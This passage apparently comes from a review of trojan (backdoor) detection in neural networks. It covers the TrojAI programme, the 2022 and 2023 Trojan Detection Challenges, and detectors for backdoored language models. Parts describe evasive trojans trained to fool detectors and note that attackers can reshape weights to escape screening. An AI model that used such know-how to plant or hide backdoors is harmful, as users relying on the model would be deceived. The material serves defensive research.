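Trojans may also be harder to detect in larger models. In round 9's question-answering task, the classifiers did better on the simpler models, DistilBERT and Electra, than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can absorb a trojan with little visible change, while one that needs all its weights for its main task has to give something up. They propose that developers avoid networks much larger than a task requires, though this defence is untested. TrojAI's wider results also suggest that detection is harder in larger models.

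### Weight signatures without labelled examples

Some weight-based detectors do not need other networks for comparison. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Greg Fields and colleagues examined only the final layer, which has one row of weights for each label. The network multiplies each row by the features from the previous layer to get the score for that label.

During training, an image of a given class moves that class's row of the final layer's weight matrix towards the image's features and the other rows away from them. In most networks the features cannot be negative, because they come from a ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Images of only one class therefore increase the weights in an ordinary row. In the row for a trojan's target label, triggered images of every other class also increase the weights, so the row's average weight should be unusually high.

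Fields and colleagues measure this with Dixon's Q, a test for a single outlier. It divides the gap between the two highest averages by the range of all the averages. Suppose that eight labels have these invented averages:

−0.031, −0.030, −0.029, −0.028, −0.027, −0.026, −0.025, −0.013.

The gap between the two highest averages is 0.012 and the range is 0.018, so Q is 0.67. For eight labels, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the label with the highest average is the suspected target.

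Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the networks with polygon-shaped patch triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. They give conflicting miss rates for Instagram-filter triggers, 2% in one place and 16.3% in another, both at a false alarm rate of 9%. The signal was generally stronger when a larger share of the training images carried the trigger.

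The test relies on the trigger working on images of every class and leading to a single target. If a network had two trojans with different targets, the rows for both targets might have high averages. In the example, raising the second-highest average to −0.014 would shrink the gap to 0.001 and Q to 0.06, and the network would pass. The natural spread of the averages also differs between architectures, so Reese and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with labelled networks when available.

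*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a detector that also needs no data but calculates more indicators for each class. They include the absolute mean, spread and overall size of the class's row of weights, its bias (a constant added to the class's score), and the average difference in direction between its weights and those of the other classes. A trojan that left the average weight unchanged might still stand out on another indicator. But each extra indicator also gives a clean class another chance to look unusual, so the thresholds matter more.

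### A trojan or a production process

The linear classifier's scores on the contest networks could partly reflect the extra training that the trojaned ones had received.

The TrojAI image and language rounds are better evidence on this point, because both the clean and the trojaned networks had been fine-tuned from pre-trained models. In a better-controlled experiment, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks of their own from scratch on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using two architectures and two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. Clean and trojaned networks had the same average accuracy to the nearest percentage point, and every trigger worked almost all the time. After sorting, the detector needed only 20 labelled networks to exceed an AUROC of 95% on either architecture.

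They then trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other:

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 48% | 83% |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 45% | 97% |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 63% | 100% |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 47% | 99% |

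The sorted detector had evidently learned something that the two kinds of trojan share. That could be specific to one way of making the networks, since the same researchers made them all. A stronger test would vary both the trigger and the way the attacker inserts the trojan, as Xu and colleagues did for MNTD.

The linear classifier failed in round 13, where the test networks differed more substantially from the training networks, both in their triggers and in other respects. It scored 52%, and its cross-entropy was 1.14, much worse than always answering 50%, so it often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Only one competing method exceeded 80%, and it used a form of trigger inversion. IUB's classifier did handle the smaller change in the Final Round.

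None of these tests involved an attacker who set out to defeat a weight classifier. The evasive track scored entries on their outputs and accuracy, so teams had little reason to worry about weight statistics. Mazeika and colleagues took the success of weight analysis as a sign that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, but Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can deliberately alter weight patterns to avoid detection. They also note that a weight classifier gives only a probability, with no trigger that a buyer could test. They suggest using it as a fast first screen, then running trigger inversion on the networks it flags.

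## Recovering the target label and the trigger

A buyer who knows only that a network is probably trojaned can do little except reject it. If they also knew the target label, they could distrust that one output and form some idea of what the attacker wants. If they knew the trigger, they could test whether the network is trojaned by adding the trigger to clean images and seeing whether the network's answers change. They could also look for the trigger in incoming images.

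A recovered trigger can also help remove the trojan. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, added recovered triggers to clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained the classifiers a little further on these images. For patch trojans in CIFAR-10 classifiers, ASR fell from 94.4% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.7% to 90.3%. Triggers recovered with Neural Cleanse did nearly as well on these trojans, leaving an ASR of 9.5%. But a badly recovered trigger can leave the trojan almost intact. When the trojan's trigger reduced the number of colour levels across the whole image, the Neural Cleanse triggers lowered ASR only from 99.8% to 97.6%, while the DISTIL triggers lowered it to 9.0%.

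### The two analysis tracks

In the 2022 contest's Target Label Prediction Track, teams named the label that each trojan forces. In its Trigger Synthesis Track, they marked the part of the image that the trigger covers. Each track had its own 2,000 networks: 500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final test, with equal numbers from the four image collections. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Analysis Track (Target Label Prediction)* (2022) and *Analysis Track (Trigger Synthesis)* (2022) pages, both tracks followed the evasive track's timetable and submission limits.

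Every network in both tracks was trojaned, and the teams knew it, so a method could not raise a false alarm. This makes the tasks easier than a buyer's, because a buyer does not know whether a network is trojaned. The organisers used their own evasive trojans, which have high specificity and leave a network resembling a clean one.

The label track mixed patch and blended triggers. The trigger track used only patches, because a blended trigger covers the whole image and has no location to find. Each patch was a rectangle of randomly coloured pixels, with its own size and position.

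Neural Cleanse and ABS already produce a suspected label and a trigger mask, so Mazeika and colleagues could use them with little change. They gave MNTD a new final stage that chose a label in one track and the corners of a box in the other. They left ABS out of the trigger track because its designers had built it mainly for detection. These were the results on the test networks:

| Method | Target label: accuracy | Trigger mask: overlap (IoU) |
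|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| ABS | 41.6% | not tested |
| MNTD | 28.6% | 5.5% |

### Naming the target label

The chance of guessing a label correctly depends on how many there are. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10 classes each, the German traffic signs have 43, and CIFAR-100 has 100. With equal numbers of networks from each collection, random guessing is right

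(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/43 + 1/100) / 4 = 5.8%

of the time, or on about 58 of the 1,000 test networks. HRI was wrong on only 14.

All three older detectors did much better than guessing. This partly answers the worry that the organisers' versions of Neural Cleanse and ABS were faulty, since a badly broken version would not find the right label among dozens of candidates in 40% or 55% of networks. In mmazeika's note of November 2022, the organisers wrote that Neural Cleanse and ABS performed similarly to MNTD. That fits the trigger scores, but Neural Cleanse identified the target label almost twice as often as MNTD.

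Recovering the target label is easier for Neural Cleanse than detecting the trojan, because the target label's mask only has to be the smallest, not abnormally small. In the earlier example with ten invented mask sizes, a mask of 42 would have let the network pass as clean, but Neural Cleanse would still have identified the right target.

MNTD probably had too few training examples. The 500 training networks included 125 for each image dataset, which for CIFAR-100 is an average of 1.25 per label. If the organisers drew target labels uniformly at random, the chance that a given label never appeared among the 125 is 0.99¹²⁵, or about 28%. A meta-classifier that must learn separately what each target label looks like has no examples of the missing labels. Neural Cleanse avoids this problem because it runs the same search on every label.

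Accuracy may differ greatly between collections. A method that was perfect on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and guessed on the other two would have an overall accuracy of 50.8%, not far below Neural Cleanse's. The organisers calculated accuracy for each collection, but Mazeika and colleagues report only the overall figures.

### Scoring a trigger mask

The Trigger Synthesis Track used intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of how well two regions match. If T is the set of pixels that the trigger covers and P is the set that a method predicts,

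IoU = (pixels in both T and P) / (pixels in T or P or both).

A perfect match scores 100% and two regions that do not touch score 0%. Suppose that the trigger is a 5 × 5 patch, which covers 25 pixels:

| Prediction | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 box, two pixels too far right and one too low | 3 × 4 = 12 | 25 + 25 − 12 = 38 | 32% |
| 10 × 10 box around the whole trigger | 25 | 100 | 25% |
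| 3 × 3 box inside the trigger | 9 | 25 | 36% |

All three predictions would help someone decide where to look, but their scores are low. IoU is a strict measure for small regions, so HRI's 28.4% is better than it may sound. Mazeika and colleagues found that HRI's masks overlapped the true trigger most of the time. If "most" means between half and all of the networks, the average IoU among networks with some overlap is between 28% and 57%.

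The baselines' scores could reflect almost no information about the trigger. A method that marked the entire image would have an IoU equal to the trigger's share of the image. For an 8 × 8 patch on a 32 × 32 image, that is 64/1,024, or 6.3%, about the same as the scores of Neural Cleanse and MNTD. Mazeika and colleagues do not report the average patch size or the score for marking the whole image, so it is unclear whether either baseline found anything. In their illustrated examples, MNTD's boxes rarely touch the trigger.

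### Intended and unintended triggers

Scoring a recovered trigger against the true one makes sense only if the true one can be identified from the network. Suppose an attacker trains a digit classifier to output 7 when a red and blue patch appears in the top left corner, and training accidentally makes a white patch in the bottom right corner work too. A method that finds the white patch would score 0%, even though it has found a real fault and may have no way to tell which patch the attacker intended.

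Specificity removes most of this ambiguity. If a network behaves normally on every pattern except the intended trigger, then any pattern that forces the target label must be the right answer. If the network also accepts the trigger shifted one pixel right and one down, a search can return the shifted copy, which for a 5 × 5 patch has an IoU of only 16/34, or 47%, with the original. The more strictly the network rejects near misses, the closer a working pattern must be to the original. Mazeika and colleagues used this argument to call the task well-defined, since they had trained their networks to behave normally on incorrect triggers.

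Training can include only a sample of the incorrect triggers, though. A 5 × 5 patch has 25 pixels with three colour channels each, and every channel in the contest's patches was either on or off, so there are 2⁷⁵ possible patterns for one position, or about 4 × 10²². The true trigger is probably much better defined in these networks than in ordinary trojaned networks, but it is probably not the only pattern that works, because an optimiser could still find one that training missed.

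A low IoU can mean either that the search failed or that it found an unintended trigger. A tester could tell which by stamping the recovered pattern on clean images, since the model would predict the target label if the pattern were an unintended trigger but not if the search had failed. This test was not possible in the Trojan Detection Challenge track, because the rules required teams to submit only the trigger's location and shape, not its pattern.

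### Why labels were easier to recover than triggers

A method can get the label right without finding the true trigger. In the example with the white patch, the mask is completely wrong, but the label is right because both patches lead to 7. A blurred, shifted or partial copy of the trigger also gives the correct label. All these errors lowered a method's score in the trigger track but not in the label track.

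There are also far fewer possible labels than possible triggers. The label is one of at most 100, while a 32 × 32 image contains 528 × 528 = 278,784 different rectangles, and a search that does not assume a rectangle has vastly more shapes to consider. The abstract of *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* calls the enormous search space a major challenge for recovering triggers. The proposed method favours triggers with a simple shape and looks for a diverse set of candidates.

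A trojan also leaves traces of its target label that are unrelated to the trigger's position, such as the unusual row of final-layer weights that Fields and colleagues looked for. A defender can compare the layer's rows without reconstructing any image, but to locate the trigger, they have to trace its effect back through every layer to the pixels.

Exness identified target labels well but recovered triggers poorly. It named 95.5% of the target labels, about three percentage points below HRI, but its IoU was 11.1%, much less than half of HRI's. HRI and PurdueRutgers worked separately but had almost equal IoUs. Both used trigger inversion, so their scores may be near the limit of what that approach could achieve on these networks, although two teams are too few to be sure.

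### What evasive training hindered

The target-label results support Mazeika and colleagues' view that stronger detectors can find evasive trojans. Someone with 500 labelled examples from one source could identify the target label in nearly every new network from that source, even though the organisers had made the trojans hard to detect.

It is less certain that evasive training caused the older tools' poor scores, because these tracks also lack a comparison with ordinary trojans. Mirzaei and colleagues' tests on trojaned traffic-sign classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection, allow a rough comparison. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 65% of the networks with ordinary patch trojans and the same share of those with blended ones. Its 55.7% in the contest is only about nine points lower, and the contest included CIFAR-100, which has more than twice as many labels as the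 traffic-sign data. The networks and software differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of evasion, but the results suggest that Neural Cleanse was far from reliable at this task even on ordinary trojans.

The second-place team's result is the most useful one for a buyer who has no labelled examples. The team, PurdueRutgers, combined two inversion methods, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor. K-Arm decides during the search which labels to search further, and PixelBackdoor is the mask-free search by Tao and colleagues. According to Mazeika and colleagues, such methods usually do not need example networks, although they work better when their settings are tuned on some. The team's score of 96.2% therefore probably depended much less on the 500 labelled networks than a meta-classifier's score would have. A buyer who used the same tools with settings tuned on other networks might do worse, but nobody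 in the contest tested that.

Neither track included trojans from the teams that won the evasive contest, and participants in the Final Round only had to detect whether each network was trojaned. Nobody measured how well the winning teams' trojans hide their target labels, so the 98.6% figure applies only to the organisers' less evasive trojans.

### Inversion methods that search differently

The trigger track assumed that a trigger has a fixed place in the image. Some triggers have none, such as a slight warp of the whole picture or a change of photographic style. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that methods like Neural Cleanse, which look for a small, constant patch, are poorly suited to such triggers. Their method, FeatureRE, instead looks for a regularity in the network's activations. When they plotted the activations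 of trojaned CIFAR-10 classifiers, triggered images produced nearly the same values in a small group of neurons, whatever else was in the picture.

FeatureRE searches for this group of neurons and for a function that changes images so that the group takes its shared values. A small image-to-image network represents the function, so the change can be a warp, a filter or a patch. The search keeps the altered images close to the originals, the shared values nearly constant and the group small. FeatureRE reports a trojan if the function makes the model give more than 80% of images the suspected label.

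On traffic-sign classifiers with a warping trojan, FeatureRE classified 18 of 20 networks correctly, compared with 15 for ABS and 10 for TABOR, a variant of trigger inversion. Wang, Mei and colleagues could then disable the trojan by reversing the sign of the activations of the neurons they had found. Using ten clean images per class, this cut the average ASR to 0.26% across their tests and barely changed accuracy on clean images. The method does not mark a region of the image, so IoU could not measure its success.

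To avoid adversarial noise, DISTIL searches only among patterns that its image generator can make. At each step, it steers the pattern towards the suspected target label and away from a source label. It accepts a pattern only if the classifier's confidence in the target is high, for example at least 95%, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

DISTIL then adds the pattern to images of the source class and subtracts the average probability of the source label from that of the target label. If the classifier gives the target 80% and the source 10% on average, the score is 0.70. If it gives the target 30% and the source 50%, the score is −0.20. The predicted target label is the one in the pair with the highest score. The search needs no clean images, but this test uses some.

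With 43 traffic signs there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs to check. A faster version pairs each suspected target only with the class that the network represents most differently from it, which leaves 43 searches. In the six TrojAI rounds that Mirzaei and colleagues tested, the faster version was two to six percentage points less accurate at telling trojaned networks from clean ones.

DISTIL identified the correct target label for 80% of the traffic-sign classifiers with patch trojans and 85% of those with blended trojans. Mirzaei and colleagues report that it averages 72.0% across eleven kinds of attack, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse and 65% for the best of the other methods. The accuracies published for individual attacks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each attack was tested on about 20 networks, so a single network could account for many of the differences between methods.

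Mirzaei and colleagues did not test DISTIL on the contest's networks, and it might not suit them, because its generator learned from realistic images and the contest's triggers were patches of random pixels. They compare recovered triggers with real ones by eye and report no IoU, so their results can't be compared directly with HRI's 28.4%. Their evidence that the generator helps comes from detection. In one TrojAI round, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 60.5% when they searched the pixels directly instead of using the generator, even though the direct search had clean images.

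### Unintended triggers in the 2023 contest

The organisers ran the contest again in 2023 with language models, and this time the main task in one half was to find the triggers. Each trojan made the model continue a piece of text, the trigger, with a particular harmful text, the payload. In one example, the trigger was a sentence about investing and the payload was a system command that would run if the model's output were connected to a terminal.

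*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes a contest that used two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 100 payloads with ten triggers apiece. Teams received the trojaned model, the model before tampering, the full list of payloads, and all 200 triggers for 20 of the payloads. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

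The score had two parts: the share of cases in which a team's text forced the model to produce the payload, and recall, which measured how closely the text resembled the intended triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, who came first on the smaller model and second on the larger, forced the payloads 97% and 98% of the time. Nobody's recall exceeded 17%, and random text scored about 14% to 16% because it shared some words with the true triggers. The leading teams had found hundreds of texts that produced the payloads, but almost none of the triggers the organisers had planted.

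The organisers had tried to prevent this by training the models to resist standard searches. Straznickas and colleagues measured how well that worked by starting a search at the intended trigger, where it would stay if no nearby text forced the payload better. In the smaller model from the final test, the search stayed at about 33% of the intended triggers, up from 5.5% in the practice version. It moved away from the rest, and improving the search alone would not fix this, because the search was looking for the text that best forces the payload, and the intended trigger often was not that text.

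*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) also examined the difficulty of telling intended triggers from unintended ones in this contest. This is hard partly because the same kind of search can often make an untrojaned model produce chosen text, and people use it to get around safety training. Finding a text that produces the payload is therefore weak evidence that the model has a trojan, and even weaker evidence that the text is the intended trigger.

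In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri reported that while he searched for a trigger for one payload, the model kept producing other payloads. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one payload's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. They guessed that training had linked the trojans inside the model, but did not test this. If so, a defender who found one trojan could use it to look for others, including ones whose payloads they did not know.

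A real defender would usually lack the list of payloads, the example triggers and the original model, and Straznickas and colleagues considered recovery very hard without them. They thought detecting whether someone had tampered with a model was probably much easier, but the 2023 contest did not focus on that.

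## Evidence from the TrojAI test programme

The 2022 contest lasted about four months and used only image classifiers. TrojAI's rounds ran from June 2020 to December 2024 and also covered text, malware filters, simulated robots and large language models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched the programme, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran the test server. Most of TrojAI's trojans were not trained to resemble clean networks. The results are therefore better evidence of how well detectors work on new networks than of how well they work against deliberate evasion.

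### Running detectors on secret networks

For each round, the test team trained roughly equal numbers of clean and trojaned networks and usually divided them into training, test and holdout sets. The research teams received the training set with labels, and NIST kept the other two secret. To enter, a team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection.

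Reese and colleagues explain that sending out the test networks would have let people solve part of the problem by hand. Teams in the contest's Final Round could do this because they had all 1,000 networks for four days. In TrojAI, the detection program had to classify each network without human help, as a buyer's detector would.

A team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and saw its test score each time. It could slowly fit the detector to the test networks, without ever seeing them, by keeping the changes that raised the score. Teams got no feedback from the holdout set, so results on it could reveal this overfitting.

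The test team built 19,264 networks in all:

| Kind of network | Rounds | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Malware and network security | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Two of these rounds tested ways of removing trojans. Large language models make up only 1% of the total, so the programme provides much less evidence about them than about small classifiers.

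The trojans were more varied than those in the contest. An object detector finds and labels every object in a picture, and one trigger made the network miss a single zebra while still finding the others. Some reinforcement-learning agents had to cross a grid to a green square without touching lava. The trojaned agents walked into the lava when they saw the trigger, which in one round was a cross of five lava squares. That pattern could occur by chance in the normal environment, so an attacker would not have to tamper with what the agent saw.

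The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Early detectors often gave the right answer with poorly calibrated probabilities, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities to avoid that penalty. The programme later switched to AUROC.

### Overfitting

The test team checked detectors for overfitting and over-specialisation. A detector overfits if it does much better on the training networks than on new networks from the same round. It is over-specialised if it works only in the round its team built it for.

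To measure overfitting, the test team ran the submissions from the February 2021 image round on the training set and the two secret sets, test and holdout. The first entry from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, one of the strongest teams, did poorly on all three. The next three overfitted, doing very well on the training networks but poorly on both secret sets. The fifth did worse on the training networks but better on the secret sets, and it was the first to reach the round's target. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have learned much about the test set from repeated submissions.

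Over-specialisation was harder to overcome. The test team ran detectors from each of the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 image rounds on the other two rounds. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's August detectors worked a little on the December networks and poorly on the February ones. A team from the chip designer ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well in December but poorly on the other two rounds. Some of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's February entries also did well on the August networks and reasonably well on the December ones, so experience with more kinds of network seems to have helped.

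All three rounds used image classifiers that one test team had made within about six months. None of the trojans was designed to evade a detector, yet most detectors lost much of their accuracy between rounds. One likely cause is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to make it misclassify them. The team used it on many of the February networks but none of the August ones.

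Combining detectors did not solve the problem. The test team trained ensembles, which turn the outputs of several detectors into one prediction, and compared their cross-entropy on the test and holdout sets. The cross-entropy of the best single detector in each round changed by 13.38% on average between the two sets, while that of one type of ensemble, a support vector machine, changed by 59.90%. If a detector's cross-entropy was 0.30 on the test set, increases of those sizes would raise it to 0.34 or 0.48 on the holdout set. The ensembles had probably overfitted, and their members often made the same mistakes. The average correlation between detectors was above 0.6, so adding another detector often helped little.

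### Moving to other kinds of network

The test team could not run most detectors on a different kind of task, because a detector for image classifiers expects images and a fixed list of labels. Teams could reuse the general technique, but they had to adapt and retrain it. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that worked on images often failed on text.

Results were uneven, as SRI International's classifiers show. One, based on histograms of a network's weights, did poorly on PDF malware filters and image classifiers. After retraining for other rounds, it had an AUROC of 98% on agents in the lava world, 88% on object detectors and 77% on the three language tasks of round 9. Another classifier examined how the weights would change in response to suspected triggers. Its AUROC was 90% on image classifiers and 91% on the PDF filters, but only 51% on the object detectors of February 2023.

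SRI's detector for reinforcement learning agents transferred more easily to a new setting. It used a classifier trained on measurements of how strongly each part of an agent's view affected its choices. Clean agents respond to lava ahead by avoiding it, and the trojaned agents lacked that response. The detector scored 99% in the first lava world and, without retuning, 98% in a second where the lava was placed randomly. The triggers differed between the two worlds, but in both the trojan made the agent enter lava. The detector probably transferred because it looked for this shared harmful tendency, so it might not have recognised a trojan that made the agent do something else.

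### Weight analysis and network size

Weight analysis was fast and often accurate on small networks. ICSI, a computer science institute in California, summarised each layer or channel of a network with statistics such as the mean, the norms and the singular values of its weights, and gave them to an ordinary classifier. Its results over seven rounds were:

| Round | Task | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
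|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware | 99% | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 75% | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 99% | 0.09 |
| 15 | Text | 95% | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware | 99% | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware | 72% | 0.97 |

In most of these rounds, checking all the networks took between 9 and 17 minutes. In round 18, the classifier's cross-entropy was worse than 0.69, the score for always answering 50%, so it was sometimes confidently wrong. It also did poorly in round 13, where the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues had failed too.

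ICSI then varied the size of the network while keeping the dataset and trigger fixed. Detection became less accurate as the networks grew, which fits Huster and colleagues' suggestion that spare weights can absorb a trojan. In a hypothetical case where a trojan must raise the target label's score by 10 and each weight it uses receives an input of 1, ten spare weights would each have to rise by 1, but 10,000 would each have to rise by only 0.001. Such a small change is easy to miss among the random differences between two training runs.

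Detection may also decline with network size for a reason unrelated to how well the trojan is hidden. A larger network has more layers to summarise, so the classifier has more features to learn from and needs more labelled networks to avoid overfitting, but TrojAI usually supplied fewer in its later rounds. ICSI also warns that designs are hard to compare, since trojans may be more visible in ResNets than in VGG, another common design. The decline with size is plausible, but these results do not separate the two causes.

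Detection also depends on how the networks were trained. The linear classifier subtracts the weights of a shared pre-trained original, which is impossible when networks start from random weights. The test team trained networks from scratch whenever it could, which made weight analysis harder, but it could not do this for large language models.

### Trigger inversion on larger networks

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger networks. The Purdue researchers' AUROC was steady, at 90–92% in four image rounds, 92–94% in five text rounds, and 96% and 93% in the two object-detection rounds.

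One reason may be that inversion looks for the trojan's behaviour, which must exist in a network of any size for the attack to work. Inversion also depends less on labelled examples. In March 2021, the teams had 1,656 training networks for a round on sentiment, in which Purdue's AUROC was 94% and Indiana University's was 95%. A month later, they had 48 for a similar round. Purdue's AUROC stayed at 94%, while Indiana's fell to 79%. The second round may also have been harder in other ways, so the smaller number of examples may not explain the whole drop.

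The main difficulty is the amount of computation. For object detectors, a search has to consider every pair of classes and many possible positions in each image. Earlier scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per network, while the rules of round 10 allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN needed only a few hundred seconds. It first picks a few pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to involve, then searches for a patch that changes one class into the other. This search starts with all the candidate boxes around an object and gradually narrows to those that respond most. ODSCAN led round 13 with an AUROC of 93%.

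The published results somewhat overstate how well trigger inversion works. The list of scores covers 17 rounds in which some method of this kind performed acceptably, and it leaves out other rounds. It also includes detectors that do not search for a trigger, such as SRI's detector for lava-world agents. The limits of Neural Cleanse, such as its need for a small trigger, also remain.

Trojans that work only some of the time are also harder to find, because the search can no longer look for a pattern that works almost always. ODSCAN had a related problem even when the real trigger was reliable. The triggers it recovered often worked on only 50–70% of images, because the network responded only to a close copy of the real one. Clean object detectors also have patches that work on more than 50% of images. Because the success rate could not separate clean networks from trojaned ones, ODSCAN also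 measures how confident the network is about each changed box. An attacker who accepted a lower success rate would presumably make the overlap worse, and the trojan could still be harmful. Reese and colleagues cite *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of trojaned language models, in which even trojans with low success rates made it much easier to get round a model's safety training.

### Large language models

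Two teams, SRI and Purdue, achieved a perfect AUROC in the language-model round of April 2024 without relying on finding the trigger. SRI looked for sequences of words that the model had memorised unusually strongly, and Purdue searched for the text that the trojan produces.

Purdue's method, BAIT, uses the fact that a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each choice depending on the text so far. If an attacker trains the model to produce a fixed sentence, each token of that sentence becomes a strong cue for the next. BAIT adds the same candidate token after each of a set of ordinary prompts and measures how strongly the model favours one particular next token, averaged over the prompts. It then adds that token and repeats the process.

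Suppose a trojan forces the model to output "Michael! He is the best!" In a clean model, what follows "Michael" depends on the prompt, so no single continuation has a high average probability across prompts. In a trojaned model, the rest of the sentence tends to follow "Michael" whatever the prompt is. BAIT does not need the attacker's trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a forced sentence and reports a trojan if the best resulting sequence scores above 0.9.

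The Purdue researchers tested BAIT on 125 language models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. Its average AUROC was 98%, compared with 61% for five adapted search methods. In TrojAI, an unchanged BAIT also scored 100% on its first attempt at a revised version of the April round.

A perfect score there is limited evidence, since the test set had only 12 models. If six were trojaned and the scores followed bell curves, a detector with a true AUROC of 95% would still score 100% about four times in ten. The trojans were also easy to detect because the test team had trained the models to respond to an exact phrase with an exact text, and a model would often complete a trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" when given only its first token.

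For the next round, the test team made the response less predictable. A trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. The models wrote advertisements that had not appeared in their training and often related them to the question. A method that looks for one fixed sentence has much less to find in such a model. Purdue's researchers report winning both language-model rounds, but their published AUROC covers only the first.

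This may be why Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security crisis despite the perfect scores. They expect triggers based on abstract ideas or on how a conversation develops, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. They have limited evidence for such a strong claim, because the programme tested few language models and its detectors did well on the simplest trojans.

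Later work on a different kind of detector shows how much detection can depend on a trojan producing a predictable response. *ConfGuard* (2025) presents a detector that checks a language model's output as the model runs, and reports near-perfect results for five types of attack on three models. *LoRAScan* (2026) tested ConfGuard on a wider set of trojans and found that it did well only when the trojan made the model refuse a request. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, which a model produces with high confidence. ConfGuard did poorly when the trojan made the model comply with harmful requests or write negative text, where the wording varies.

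*LoRAScan* reports that its method rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered inputs and accepted 96.59% of as many clean ones. The comparison with ConfGuard comes from LoRAScan's developers, so the choice of tests may favour their method. Both detectors run when an input arrives, when the trigger may be present, whereas BAIT has to judge the model in advance. Still, the reason for ConfGuard's failures would apply to any detector that relies on a trojan producing predictable text.

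### Natural trojans

Clean networks can acquire weaknesses that look like trojans, such as the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues described. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans and give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass. The test team came to prefer "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

To find likely cases, the test team took each research team's best detector in a round and marked a clean network as a candidate if at least half of these detectors called it trojaned. Over the first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean networks were candidates, or about 7%. The share reached 14% in two rounds and was 1% in another. Some candidates may have had no exploitable weakness, since the label shows only that several detectors misclassified them.

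The test team then checked whether the candidates had been made differently from other clean networks. In round 4, which had six candidates, the check for one setting worked roughly like this:

1. Draw 10,000 random groups of six clean networks.
2. Compare the candidates' values of the setting with those of each random group, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. Average these gaps, and do the same for every random group.
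4. Mark the setting as unusual if the candidates' average gap is larger than that of 95% of the random groups.

In round 4, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which was higher for the candidates than for other clean networks. It was also higher for the candidates in round 5, where half of the 36 candidates had trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. These patterns did not hold in every round, and with a 95% cut-off, about one setting in 20 would stand out by chance. Many networks with the same settings caused no false alarms.

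The test team used adversarial training to make clean networks less likely to look trojaned, yet the networks with the most of it misled the detectors more often. The Purdue researchers, by contrast, found that clean networks without adversarial training in round 2 had many natural triggers, which caused substantial numbers of false alarms. However, the test team counted only two candidates among that round's 72 clean networks, perhaps because the best detectors had already learned to filter out natural triggers.

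Purdue's filter, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If two people's faces differ only in the nose, for example, swapping their noses should swap the network's answers. Ex-Ray finds the smallest group of neurons whose values, when swapped between two classes, have this effect. It then finds the group that separates clean images from images with the suspected trigger. If the two groups largely overlap, the trigger probably imitates a real feature, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

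The test team also searched directly for patches that would fool the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. It tried three sizes, on the sign and on the background, and ran each search five times. The results for clean and trojaned networks were broadly similar. The largest patches changed the label of most images in both groups, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. On average, the patches worked slightly less well on the trojaned networks. The main difference was in small patches on the sign, which were the same size as the real triggers. Only trojaned networks had a long tail of very effective patches of this kind, and some of these resembled the actual trigger.

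A detector that only checks whether some patch can force a label will therefore confuse trojaned networks with clean but exploitable ones. Calling one of these clean networks trojaned counts as an error in a test, even though a buyer may want to reject it too. The difference is whether somebody planted the weakness, and the network itself may contain no evidence of that.

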